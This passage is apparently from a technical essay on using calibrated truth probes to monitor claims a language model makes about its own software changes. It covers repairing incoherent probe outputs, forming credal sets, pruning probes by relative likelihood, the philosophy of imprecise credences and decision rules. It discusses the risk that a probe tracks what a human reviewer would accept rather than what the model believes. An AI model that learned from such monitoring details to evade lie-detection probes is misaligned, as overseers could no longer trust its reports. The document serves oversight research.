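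The most direct evidence about probes comes from Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained calibrated probes on 12 language models, with three outputs for each statement: the probabilities that it is true, false or neither. They then compared the outputs for a statement $P$, a second statement $x$, and the conditional "Given $x$, $P$". In the three-valued logic they use, a conditional counts as neither true nor false when its condition is false. "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway" can therefore be true only if Oslo is in Norway, and a probe that gives the conditional 0.93 and the plain statement 0.90 is incoherent. (An ordinary conditional probability may exceed the unconditional one, so the test is specific to this logic.)

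In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. Even the smallest violation counts as a failure, so this is less bad than it sounds. Dies and colleagues also measured how far the outputs were from the nearest coherent ones. The typical adjustment per number was 0.015 for statements about the locations of cities, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for definitions of words. Mass Mean probes, which are simpler and aren't designed to give calibrated three-way probabilities, were further from coherence. So carefully calibrated probes are roughly coherent, at least on pairs of simple statements. Coherence could be worse on longer chains of related claims.

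### Repairing a probe's outputs

The same idea of distance gives a method of repair: replace the outputs with the nearest coherent ones. For a claim and its negation, this is what CCS already does when it averages its two estimates. If the outputs are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the repaired probability $a$ should make

$$(a - p^+)^2 + \big((1 - a) - p^-\big)^2$$

as small as possible. The solution is $a = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^+ + 1 - p^-)$, which is the CCS average.

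Conjunctions need a further constraint. Suppose a probe gives probability 0.8 that a software change leaves the access controls intact, 0.7 that it leaves the audit log intact, and 0.3 that it leaves both intact. The first two outputs imply probabilities of 0.2 that the access controls are damaged and 0.3 that the audit log is, so the probability that at least one is damaged can't exceed 0.5. The probability that both are intact must therefore be at least 0.5, so 0.3 is too low. The nearest coherent numbers are about 0.733, 0.633 and 0.367, which satisfy the constraint up to rounding (0.733 + 0.633 − 1 = 0.366). Each output moves by about 0.067, slightly more than the typical adjustment that Dies and colleagues found for definitions.

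Repair should come after calibration, because Platt scaling treats each statement separately and can undo a repair. If a probe gives a claim 0.75 and its negation 0.25, and calibration adds 0.4 to both pre-sigmoid sums, the outputs become 0.82 and 0.33, which add up to 1.15. Repair should be followed by a check that it hasn't made the calibration much worse.

Overseers who want a range also have to repair each probe's incoherence separately. Hess and Levine's procedure repairs all the probes at once, which also removes the disagreement between them.

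Repair can hide useful information. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability judgements of seven frontier language models obey the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model had got that item wrong. If probes behave the same way, a claim that needed a large repair deserves more suspicion than its repaired probability suggests, so the size of the repair is worth recording.

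### Three forms of the set

Suppose two calibrated and repaired probes assess the same software change. The first assigns a probability of 0.25 to the claim that the access controls are intact and 0.75 to the claim that the audit log is intact. The second assigns 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. There are three common ways to combine their outputs.

| Form | Pairs of probabilities it contains | Expected number of intact protections |
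|---|---|---|
| Finite set | (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |
| Convex hull | all pairs between 0.25 and 0.75 that add up to 1 | 1 |
| Separate intervals | all pairs between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

All three give each claim the same lower and upper probability. But under both probes, the expected number of intact protections is one, and the separate intervals don't preserve this. They allow a probability of 0.75 for both claims, or 0.25 for both, although neither probe outputs either pair.

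The hull keeps the information because it applies one weighting to all statements. With weight $\lambda$ on the first probe, the two probabilities are $0.75 - 0.5\lambda$ and $0.25 + 0.5\lambda$, which always add up to 1. Separate intervals in effect allow a different weighting for each statement.

The hull contains every average that some weighting of the probes would produce, and nothing else. It might seem that averaging two members of the hull could lead outside it, but it can't. Take one member with weights $\lambda_m$ on the probes' probability functions $p_m$ and another with weights $\mu_m$, and mix them in the proportions $t$ and $1 - t$:

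$$t \sum_m \lambda_m p_m + (1 - t) \sum_m \mu_m p_m = \sum_m \big[t\lambda_m + (1 - t)\mu_m\big]\, p_m$$

The new weights aren't negative and add up to $t + (1 - t) = 1$, so the mixture is another weighted average of the same probes. Reporting the hull therefore means reporting every possible weighted average without choosing the weights.

The finite set makes more sense than its convex hull if overseers think that exactly one probe is right. The hull adds probability assignments that no probe gives, and some of these lack properties that all the originals share. Suppose one probe gives two claims 0.2 each and their conjunction 0.04, while another gives them 0.8 each and their conjunction 0.64. The claims are independent under both probes, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The equal-weighted average gives the claims 0.5 each and the conjunction 0.34, which is more than the 0.25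 that independence requires, so each claim is now evidence for the other.

Even one probe may leave a set of probability functions, consisting of all those that agree with its outputs on a list of statements. The first probe in the table assigned probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 to the two claims but gave no output for their conjunction, whose probability could be anything from 0 to 0.25. Overseers who care about the conjunction have to run the probe on it or accept the extra imprecision.

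### The credal wrapper

Machine-learning researchers often use intervals because they are easy to compute. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) apply them to ensembles, groups of models trained for the same task, in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their credal wrapper finds the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, then forms a credal set from all the probability distributions within these bounds.

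They illustrate it with three weather forecasts.

| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Forecast 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Interval | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2–0.7 |

The wrapper includes the distribution (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), because each number lies in its interval and they add up to 1. No weighted average of the forecasts produces it. Only forecast 2 puts rain as low as 0.1, so an average with that value must be forecast 2 itself, which gives sun 0.2, not 0.6. Including this distribution can affect a decision. A bet that wins 1 if it is sunny and loses 1 if it rains has an expected value of 0.5 under this distribution, but at most 0.4 in the hull, under forecast 1. *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of distributions within such intervals a box, and describes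 it as an outer approximation. The box contains every distribution that belongs in the credal set, and usually some that don't.

The wrapper requires the probabilities to add up to 1, which avoids a problem with bare intervals. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, describes a claim about which someone has no evidence, so that the claim and its negation both get the whole range from 0 to 1. The two identical ranges don't show how the claims are related, but every probability function in the set gives the negation 1 minus the probability of the claim. Bradley argues that the set of functions, rather than the ranges, should represent the belief. A reader who knows that one claim is the negation of the other can restore this connection, but no reader could restore the connection between the access controls and the audit log, because it comes from the probes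 and not from logic.

A system that needs a single prediction has to reduce the intervals to one distribution. In the weather example, the midpoints are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.45, which add up to 1.2, so they don't form a distribution. Wang and colleagues instead go the same fraction of the way up each interval and choose the fraction that makes the total 1. Here the fraction is 0.375, which gives 0.325 for rain, 0.2875 for sun and 0.3875 for cloud. For a single yes/no claim, the fraction is always one half, so the result is the midpoint.

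### Which probes belong in the set?

All of this assumes that overseers know which probes to include. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues report that there is no consensus in machine learning generally on how to construct credal sets in a principled and scalable way. The problem is particularly bad for truth probes because the available checks rule out so few of them.

At the extreme, the set includes every probe with the best possible CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such a probe exists for any assignment of answers to questions, so every claim gets probability 1 from one probe and 0 from another. The range is then 0 to 1 for every claim, including the claim that cats are mammals. Such a range is called vacuous, and it is useless even though it is never wrong.

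Restricting the pool to linear probes helps only a little. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights, which is generally enough to produce any combination of "yes" and "no" answers on a few hundred contrast pairs. Scaling up the weights then brings the loss as close to 0 as desired. Training won't find most of these probes, but that makes membership in the set depend on quirks of the training procedure. Burns and colleagues ran CCS from 10 random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. This is a reasonable way to choose one probe, but it gives no criterion for including others in a set.

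The range also depends on how many probes are in the pool. Adding a probe can widen it or leave it alone, but can never narrow it. Suppose the outputs for a claim were pure noise, independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then $M$ outputs would divide the line from 0 to 1 into $M + 1$ gaps with the same expected length, and the range would cover all but the two outer gaps. Its expected width is

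$$\frac{M - 1}{M + 1}$$

If probe outputs were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected range would be 0.33 for two probes, 0.67 for five, 0.82 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. Real probes trained on similar data are correlated, so their ranges should grow more slowly as probes are added. Still, if one team reports a width of 0.4 from five probes and another reports 0.6 from twenty, the second team isn't necessarily more ignorant.

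Overseers could limit the effect of redundant probes by counting features instead of probes. If retraining produces two clusters of outputs for a claim, each cluster could contribute one member to the credal set, regardless of how many probes it contains. However, overseers would have to decide what counts as a cluster, and the set would still omit any feature that no training run found.

Another option is to discard outliers. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that includes both the credal wrapper and a method that drops the most unusual members of an ensemble before taking the hull. In its benchmark of image classifiers that may abstain, how the ensemble was constructed seemed to matter more than whether its members were represented as a credal set or in some other way. But dropping outliers is risky for truth probes. If most of the candidates track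 what people would say and one tracks the model's own belief, this method could drop the probe that overseers most want to keep.

### Pruning by relative likelihood

A better reason to remove a probe is that it does badly on the trusted labels. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, use a standard statistical measure of how badly. A probe's likelihood $L$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels, and its relative likelihood compares this with the best available:

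$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')}$$

The set keeps every probe $h$ for which $\gamma(h)$ is at least some threshold $\alpha$.

Suppose three probes each answer 20 trusted questions with 90% confidence. A correct answer multiplies a probe's likelihood by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.1, so each extra mistake divides the likelihood by nine. The last column gives the probes' outputs for the claim that the access controls are intact.

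| Correct out of 20 | Likelihood | Relative likelihood | Output for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² | 1 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³ | 1/9, about 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸ | 1/9⁶, about 0.000002 | 0.05 |

Without pruning, the range is 0.05 to 0.75. A threshold of 0.1 removes the third probe and leaves 0.25 to 0.75. A threshold of 0.2 also removes the second, leaving only 0.75. The evidence against the third probe is overwhelming, but the second is removed because of one extra mistake.

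The third probe does so badly partly because it is overconfident. A probe that output 0.5 for every statement would have a relative likelihood of about 0.0006, some 300 times that of the third probe. If calibration first lowered each probe's confidence to its actual success rate (90%, 85% and 60%), the relative likelihoods would be 1, 0.14 and 0.001. Any reasonable threshold would still exclude the third probe, but a threshold of 0.12 would now keep the second, which it would have excluded without calibration. This is another reason to calibrate early, although using the same 20 labels for both calibration and the likelihoods makes every probe look better than it is.

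No threshold is right in general. A lower one makes the set more likely to contain the true probabilities but less informative. Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with ten flips of a fair coin, for which the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. The true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it but 0.8 keeps it.

Pruning can't add plausible probes that were never in the pool. Löhr and colleagues note that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster around the best fit, so the set misses models that fit slightly worse but are still plausible. To include these models, they start the members from opposite extremes and stop training each one at a different relative likelihood. Retraining supervised linear probes from new random starts would help even less than an ordinary ensemble, since it usually returns the same probe.

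Hofman, Löhr and colleagues have a method that takes less computation and gets a range from a single model. For each class, they shift the model's scores up or down by a constant amount for as long as the relative likelihood stays above the threshold. Suppose the best probe in the table has ten true and ten false trusted statements and makes one mistake in each group. At a threshold of 0.1, its pre-sigmoid sums can move by about 1.5 in either direction, which turns its output of 0.75 into a range of roughly 0.39 to 0.93. With twenty labels, the range is this wide even for a single probe, and shifting the sums covers only one of the many ways a probe could be wrong.

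### Probes that differ only on hard claims

Relative likelihood works when candidates perform differently on the trusted labels. The candidates that matter most may not. Suppose probe A tracks the truth and probe B tracks what a human reviewer would conclude, and they give the same output for every claim that overseers can verify. Their likelihoods then satisfy

$$\frac{L(A)}{L(B)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_A(y_i)}{p_B(y_i)} = 1 \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 = 1$$

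where $p_A(y_i)$ is the probability that A gives to the correct label of statement $i$. The ratio is 1 for 20 labels and for 20,000. No threshold can remove one probe without removing the other. Calibration can't separate them either, because it fits the same correction to the same outputs and labels. If A gives a hard claim 0.25 and B gives it 0.75, that range will survive any number of easy labels.

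Labels for hard claims are far more useful than labels for easy ones. Suppose someone establishes that the claim is false. A gave the correct answer a probability of 0.75 and B gave it 0.25, so B's relative likelihood falls to 1/3. After two such results it is 1/9, just above a threshold of 0.1, and after three it is 1/27. Real candidates will rarely match exactly on easy claims, but small differences there could reflect noise or wording and needn't favour the probe that tracks the truth.

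Until overseers have such labels, the range for a hard claim depends heavily on which candidate probes they choose. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 could come from two carefully chosen probes or from those left after pruning a hundred. The report should therefore state which candidates overseers started with, which labels they used to calibrate and prune them, what the threshold was and how much repair the outputs needed. If related claims matter, it should also include each probe's full set of outputs, because readers can't reconstruct them from the intervals alone.

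## Why report a range when the probes could be averaged?

Averaging the two probes' probabilities for the software claim, 0.25 and 0.75, gives 0.5, and at 0.5 approving the change has an expected utility of −5. The average would be the same if both probes gave 0.5, but then blocking the change would be best under each of them. With 0.25 and 0.75, blocking is best under the first probe and approving is best under the second, so it would help to find out which probe tracks the truth.

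That is a reason not to report the average alone. The philosophical argument for credal sets has a stronger conclusion, that overseers shouldn't have 0.5, or any other single number, as their credence if nothing in the evidence favours one weighting of the probes over another.

### The evidential argument

Levi favoured imprecise probabilities because he thought a precise probability judgement could be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence (1985, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Walley likewise held that probabilities should be imprecise where there is little evidence. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) quotes Walley and an earlier passage by Levi to argue against their view. She also responds to a more detailed argument by the philosopher James Joyce (2010).

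Joyce's example is a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. Someone who knows nothing else about the coin might spread their credence evenly over all the biases, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. But this also makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely in 100 tosses, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the 1/6 probability of a fair die landing on one, so this person should prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on the die. Joyce doubts that ignorance about a coin can justify such a definite preference.

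Weighting the probes has similar consequences. Suppose the AI submits ten changes, each with a claim to which the first probe assigns probability 0.25 and the second 0.75, and suppose the claims are independent under each probe. The probability that all ten are true is about one in a million under the first probe and 0.056 under the second. Averaging these with equal weights gives 0.0282, slightly more than the probability of a double six with two fair dice (0.0278). Overseers who adopt these weights should therefore prefer a bet on all ten claims to a bet on a double six, although they have no evidence about which probe to trust.

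A second argument for sets comes from disagreement among experts. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, build on Levi's distinction between consensus at the start of an inquiry and consensus as its outcome. People who disagree can start from what they have in common, suspend judgement on the rest, and investigate. Suspending judgement between several probability functions means keeping all of them available for inference and decisions. An average replaces them with a single function that, in general, the experts don't share and no experiment has shown to be right, so Levi compared it to the result of a vote or a bargain. The range reports what the two probes have in common, which is that neither puts the software claim below 0.25 or above 0.75.

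### Putting probabilities on the probes

A precise Bayesian, who thinks that credences should be single numbers, can reply that overseers are simply uncertain about which probe tracks the truth and should treat this like any other uncertainty. Let $w$ be their probability that the second probe tracks the truth, and assume for now that one of the two does. Their credence in the claim is then

$$p(X) = (1 - w) \times 0.25 + w \times 0.75 = 0.25 + 0.5w$$

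With $w = 0.5$ this is the plain average, and they block the change. But they also keep the second-order distribution (their probabilities for the probes), which they can use to calculate how much an investigation is worth. Suppose it would reveal which probe tracks the truth. There is a 50% chance that it is the second, in which case they would approve the change and expect to gain 2.5. Otherwise they would block it and get 0. The investigation is therefore worth 1.25. If both probes had given 0.5, it would be worth nothing. They can't calculate this value from the range alone, because it depends on $w$.

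The range also discards information that overseers may have about which probe is right. If their confidence in the second probe rises from 50% to 99%, the range stays at 0.25 to 0.75, but the weighted average rises from 0.5 to 0.745, which is enough to approve the change.

Carr argues that a precise credence doesn't claim knowledge the person lacks. Two people might both give heads a probability of 0.5, one because she knows the coin is fair and the other because he has spread his credence evenly over all the possible biases. After three heads in a row, she still gives heads on the next toss 0.5, but he gives it 0.8. The difference in what they know appears in how their credences respond to evidence, which Carr calls resilience, rather than in the initial 0.5. As for Joyce's bet, a person can have a precise credence and still doubt that her evidence supports it.

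*Should you go with your best guess?*, a defence of indeterminate beliefs, objects that low resilience isn't the same as suspending judgement. Carr answers that anyone whose credence in a claim is far from both 0 and 1 is already withholding judgement. They disagree about what suspending judgement is, and probes can't settle that. For practical purposes, though, the second-order distribution and the probes' outputs together contain all the information in the range, plus the weights.

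The second-order view also helps with two technical objections to averaging. The first is that the result can depend on whether one averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two probes give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 that the access controls are intact. An automated test passes 70% of the time if they are intact and 30% of the time if they aren't, and this time it passes. Overseers who average first go from 0.5 to 0.7 and approve the change. If they update each probe's probability first, they get 0.4375 and 0.875, which average 0.656, and they block it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that convex sets avoid this problem. In this example, the range becomes 0.4375 to 0.875 whether overseers combine the probabilities before or after updating.

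However, the problem arises only if the weights stay fixed. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) explain in *Opinion Pooling* that it makes sense to give more weight afterwards to whoever thought the evidence more likely. A pass had a probability of 0.4 under the first probe and 0.6 under the second, so equal weights should become 0.4 and 0.6. The average of the updated probabilities is then 0.4 × 0.4375 + 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.7, the same as averaging first and then updating. A precise Bayesian who also updates the weights gets this result automatically.

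The second objection is that averaging, like taking the convex hull, can make unrelated claims dependent on each other. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler describe two meteorologists who both think a biased coin has nothing to do with the weather. One gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.40 and heads 0.2, and the other gives them 0.55 and 0.6. Under the equal-weighted average, learning that the coin landed heads raises the probability of rain from 0.475 to 0.5125. The meteorologists would then have a reason to pay to learn the result of a coin toss to improve their forecast, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd. A set containing only the two original probability functions avoids this problem.

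The connection arises because the second meteorologist thought heads more likely than the first did, so seeing heads raises her weight from 0.5 to 0.75 on the weather too. Using independent weights for coins and weather fixes this. But for two claims about similar software changes, the connection is useful. If overseers verify one claim that only the second probe rated as likely, they should trust that probe more on the next. So this objection is weak against averaging probes within one domain.

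### Are the weights more arbitrary than the set?

The weak point of the second-order view is that it needs a value for $w$. As with relative likelihood, trusted labels can't help if the two probes give the same outputs on all of them. Approving the change is best when $w$ is above 5/6, so overseers who start at 0.8 will block it and those who start at 0.9 will approve it, and easy labels won't bring them closer together.

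An equally weighted average favors whichever probe has more near-copies. Six near-copies of the second probe and one of the first average about 0.68, which is enough to approve the change, but the copies hardly affect the range.

Defenders of sets object that precise credences are arbitrary, and Carr argues that the same objection applies to sets. If the evidence is too vague to support the number 0.5, it also seems too vague to require the range 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001. She considers three answers. Defenders of sets could allow several different ranges, but then it is unclear why they forbid several different precise credences. They could always use the range from 0 to 1 when the objective chances are unknown, but then almost every uncertain belief would be vacuous. Or they could let probabilities belong to the set to a greater or lesser degree. But these degrees look like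 the weights that sets were supposed to avoid, and Carr interprets them as the person's credences about what the evidence supports.

The same difficulty came up in pruning probes by relative likelihood, where raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 turned a range of 0.25 to 0.75 into the single number 0.75. A range is also more sensitive than an average to a probe that shouldn't be there. Adding a third probe that gives the claim 0.05, with a weight of 1%, lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.4955 but extends the range down to 0.05. Elkin and Pettigrew raise the same worry about an extremist expert whose credence, close to 0 or 1, makes the group's range almost vacuous.

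Carr's argument is strong against the view that the evidence requires one particular set, but overseers can report a range without holding that view. According to Carr, Walley usually treated imprecise probabilities as possibly incomplete descriptions of a person's beliefs, in which case the endpoints needn't be exactly right. On this reading, a range of 0.25 to 0.75 means that the overseers haven't settled on weights. Deciding whether to include a probe is also easier than weighting it, because overseers only have to judge whether they can dismiss it, not how much more likely it is than the others to be right.

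Overseers who can't choose an exact $w$ might still be confident that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their range for the claim is then 0.45 to 0.55, and blocking the change is best throughout that range. If they are only confident that the second probe is at least as likely as the first to be right, the range is 0.5 to 0.75, and the decision still depends on the weights. Checking a range of weights in this way seems better than insisting on equal weights or ignoring what overseers know about the probes.

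### The accuracy objection

Accuracy gives another reason to average. If the software claim is true, the squared errors of 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5625 and 0.0625, or 0.3125 on average, while the squared error of 0.5 is 0.25. The 0.3125 and 0.25 are the same if the claim is false. Elkin and Pettigrew report the general result that, unless the forecasts are all the same, the equal-weighted average always has a smaller squared error than a randomly picked forecaster would have on average. It may still do worse than the best forecaster.

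They also give a theorem about which single probability functions a group can reasonably adopt. There is an alternative that every member of the group expects to be more accurate than a given function if and only if that function lies outside the convex hull. For example, 0.75 has higher expected accuracy than 0.8 as a credence in the software claim under both probes' probabilities, but no replacement for 0.5 or 0.6 has higher expected accuracy under both. So expected accuracy supports using some weighted average of the probes' probabilities but doesn't determine the weights.

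Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that accuracy can't give anyone a reason to prefer a range to every precise credence. Her first proof assumes that accuracy is a number from 0 to 1 and that the accuracy measure treats precise credences in a standard way. It also assumes that no coherent state of belief is dominated, meaning that no alternative is more accurate in one outcome and at least as accurate in all the others.

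To see how the proof works, suppose a range of 0.6 to 0.9 scores 0.91 if the claim is true. Some precise credence must get the same score, because the scores of precise credences run continuously from 0 to 1. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, that credence is 0.7, which scores 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if the claim is false. The range must also score 0.51 if the claim is false, since otherwise one would dominate the other. Replacing the range with 0.7 would therefore lose no accuracy, whether the claim is true or false.

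A defender of sets might object to scoring a range's accuracy with a single number. Schoenfield's second proof doesn't need numerical scores, but it covers only ranges centred on 0.5, such as 0.25 to 0.75. It assumes that accuracy depends only on the person's confidence in each statement and on which statements are true. The claim and its negation both have the range 0.25 to 0.75, so the range is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. The same is true of a credence of 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 in one case, it would be more accurate in both and would therefore dominate 0.5, which the assumptions rule out.

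By the same reasoning, 0.5 is never more accurate than the range. Accuracy then couldn't explain why someone who knows a coin is fair must give heads 0.5. Schoenfield concludes that people who base all of rationality on accuracy and want to keep this rule about known chances shouldn't even permit such ranges.

One reply is to deny that accuracy is the only basis of rational belief. Schoenfield's argument leaves this open, and if there are reasons to follow the evidence other than accuracy, the evidence might require imprecision that accuracy can't explain. Another reply is to question the argument's assumptions. Elkin and Pettigrew say that there is no fully satisfactory theory of accuracy for imprecise credences yet, partly because of impossibility theorems about scoring them. But the lack of such a theory doesn't much help someone who wants to show that ranges are more accurate.

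The objection is less damaging for overseers than it sounds. The proofs show that a suitable precise credence exists, but for a range like 0.6 to 0.9, which credence that is depends on the accuracy measure. If the range scored 0.9375 when the claim is true, the matching credence would be 0.75, not 0.7. So the proofs don't supply the missing weights for averaging the probes. They are also about what to believe, while a report has to inform other people. Overseers could report an average of 0.5 together with the probes' range, but they can't say that the range is closer to the truth than the average.

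Other arguments against sets of probabilities concern action. For example, Elga (2010) claims in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that such sets permit bad choices over a series of bets.

### Is every probe's output a possible credence?

Reporting a range and averaging both treat each probe's output as a probability that the overseers might adopt. This is doubtful for a probe that tracks what a human would say. If such a probe gives the software claim 0.75, that number estimates how likely a reviewer is to accept the claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. Averaging it with another probe's 0.25, or using the two as the ends of a range, combines estimates of different things.

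Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar problem with human disagreement, using the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a colleague, Harry, who insists that 2 + 2 isn't 4. The sensible response is to conclude that something is wrong with Harry, but a set that automatically includes everyone's credences includes his too.

Overseers who know that a probe tracks human opinion can still use it as evidence. Suppose that, among hard claims like this one, 60% of those that reviewers accept are true, and so are 20% of those they reject. An output of 0.75 then translates into a probability of

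$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

Someone with only that probe could have this credence. On easy claims, reviewers are almost always right, so the same calculation would barely change 0.75. This is why the problem doesn't show up in the trusted labels.

Evidence can also justify a credence outside the range. If two independent sources each raise the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.75, together they raise it to 0.9, because each multiplies the odds by 3. Elkin and Wheeler argue that people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it should stay within the range of their opinions. Probes that read the same model's activations are closer to this case than to that of two independent sources, but the more their information differs, the less reason we have to stay within the range.

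But overseers usually don't know which probe tracks human opinion. Joyce, whom Carr quotes, includes a probability function in the set if the believer takes it to be compatible with her total evidence. If the second probe might track the truth, 0.75 might be the right credence, so 0.75 belongs in the set until someone identifies the probe as a measure of human opinion. A precise Bayesian expresses the same uncertainty with the weight $w$.

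Both approaches have so far assumed that one of the two probes tracks the truth. Suppose overseers instead give each probe a 40% chance of doing so, with a 20% chance that neither does. If neither does, the probability of the claim could be any number $x$ from 0 to 1. Their overall credence is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2$x$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so they should still block the change. Without weights, they would have no reason to exclude values below 0.25 or above 0.75, and the range would be 0 to 1.

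## Which action does a range of probabilities recommend?

With a single probability, overseers can calculate each option's expected utility and choose the highest. A range of probabilities gives each option a range of expected utilities, and these ranges can overlap. For the software change, approving has an expected utility between −12.5 and 2.5, while blocking has an expected utility of 0. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) names Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility as the main candidates, and notes that researchers rarely ask whether a credal set is useful for making decisions.

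The choice of rule matters only if different probabilities in the range favour different options. Approving the change is the best option when the probability is above 2/3. If the range were 0.70 to 0.90, approving would be worth between 1 and 7, and all the rules below would recommend it.

### Six rules

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the credal set and $E_p(a)$ the expected utility of option $a$ under the probability function $p$. The lowest and highest values of $E_p(a)$ over the set are $\underline{E}(a)$ and $\overline{E}(a)$. An option's regret under $p$ is how far it falls short of the best option under $p$, and its maximum regret is

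$$R(a) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[\max_{b} E_p(b) - E_p(a)\Big]$$

Each rule permits option $a$ if it meets the following condition, where $b$ stands for the options on the menu.

| Rule | Condition for permitting $a$ |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | $\overline{E}(a) \ge \underline{E}(b)$ for every $b$ |
| Maximality | for every $b$ there is a $p$ in $\mathcal{C}$ with $E_p(a) \ge E_p(b)$ |
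| E-admissibility | there is a $p$ in $\mathcal{C}$ with $E_p(a) \ge E_p(b)$ for every $b$ |
| Gamma-maximin | $\underline{E}(a) \ge \underline{E}(b)$ for every $b$ |
| Gamma-maximax | $\overline{E}(a) \ge \overline{E}(b)$ for every $b$ |
| Minimax regret | $R(a) \le R(b)$ for every $b$ |

Maximality and E-admissibility differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". A maximal option may match each rival under a different probability, but an E-admissible option has to match all of them under the same one. Gamma-maximin looks only at each option's worst case and Gamma-maximax only at its best case. (Many authors use the Greek letter gamma for the credal set, hence the names.)

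In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three of these rules on a small example that adapts easily to probes. Suppose the two probes again give a claim probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, but the utilities are simpler than before. Treating the claim as true has utility 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Treating it as false has utility 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. Human review always finds the right answer but takes time worth 0.6, so its utility is 0.4 in either case. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is true, the expected utilities are $p$ for treating it as true, $1 - p$ for treating it as false and 0.4 for human review.

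| | Treat as true | Treat as false | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Highest expected utility | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Maximum regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Interval dominance | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Maximality | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| E-admissibility | permitted | permitted | excluded |
| Gamma-maximin | excluded | excluded | permitted |
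| Gamma-maximax | permitted | permitted | excluded |
| Minimax regret | excluded | excluded | permitted |

Review has the best worst case, so Gamma-maximin selects it. It also has the smallest maximum regret. At $p = 0.25$, treating the claim as true is worth 0.25 and treating it as false is worth 0.75, so treating it as true has a regret of 0.5. The regret for review is at most 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35.

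Review isn't the best option under any probability in the range, so E-admissibility excludes it. Whatever $p$ is, either $p$ or $1 - p$ is at least 0.5, so one of the verdicts beats review. Maximality permits review because neither verdict beats it under every probability in the range. Review is better than treating the claim as true when $p$ is 0.25, and better than treating the claim as false when $p$ is 0.75.

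Interval dominance and maximality agree here, but interval dominance is more lenient in general. Suppose overseers could also treat the claim as true but needlessly lose 0.05 utility. At every probability in the range, this is worse than just treating the claim as true, so it isn't maximal. But interval dominance permits it, because its expected utility runs from 0.20 to 0.70, which overlaps with the range of every other option. Interval dominance compares these ranges as if the probability could be different for each option.

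*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) shows how the rules are related. Every option that Gamma-maximax selects is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Gamma-maximin's selections are always maximal but may not be E-admissible, as with the review option. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, interval dominance permits five bets, maximality four, E-admissibility three, and Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax one each. Troffaes suggests interval dominance as a quick first filter. With ten options, it takes 20 calculations of a lowest or highest expected utility, while maximality takes 90.

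### Tossing a coin between the verdicts

Suppose the overseers toss a fair coin and treat the claim as true if it lands heads and as false if it lands tails. The expected utility of this plan is

$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1 - p) = 0.5$$

under every probability, which is better than review. The plan doesn't even depend on the probes, since it has a 50% chance of giving the right verdict whether the claim is true or false. A biased coin would also beat review in both cases, as long as its probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

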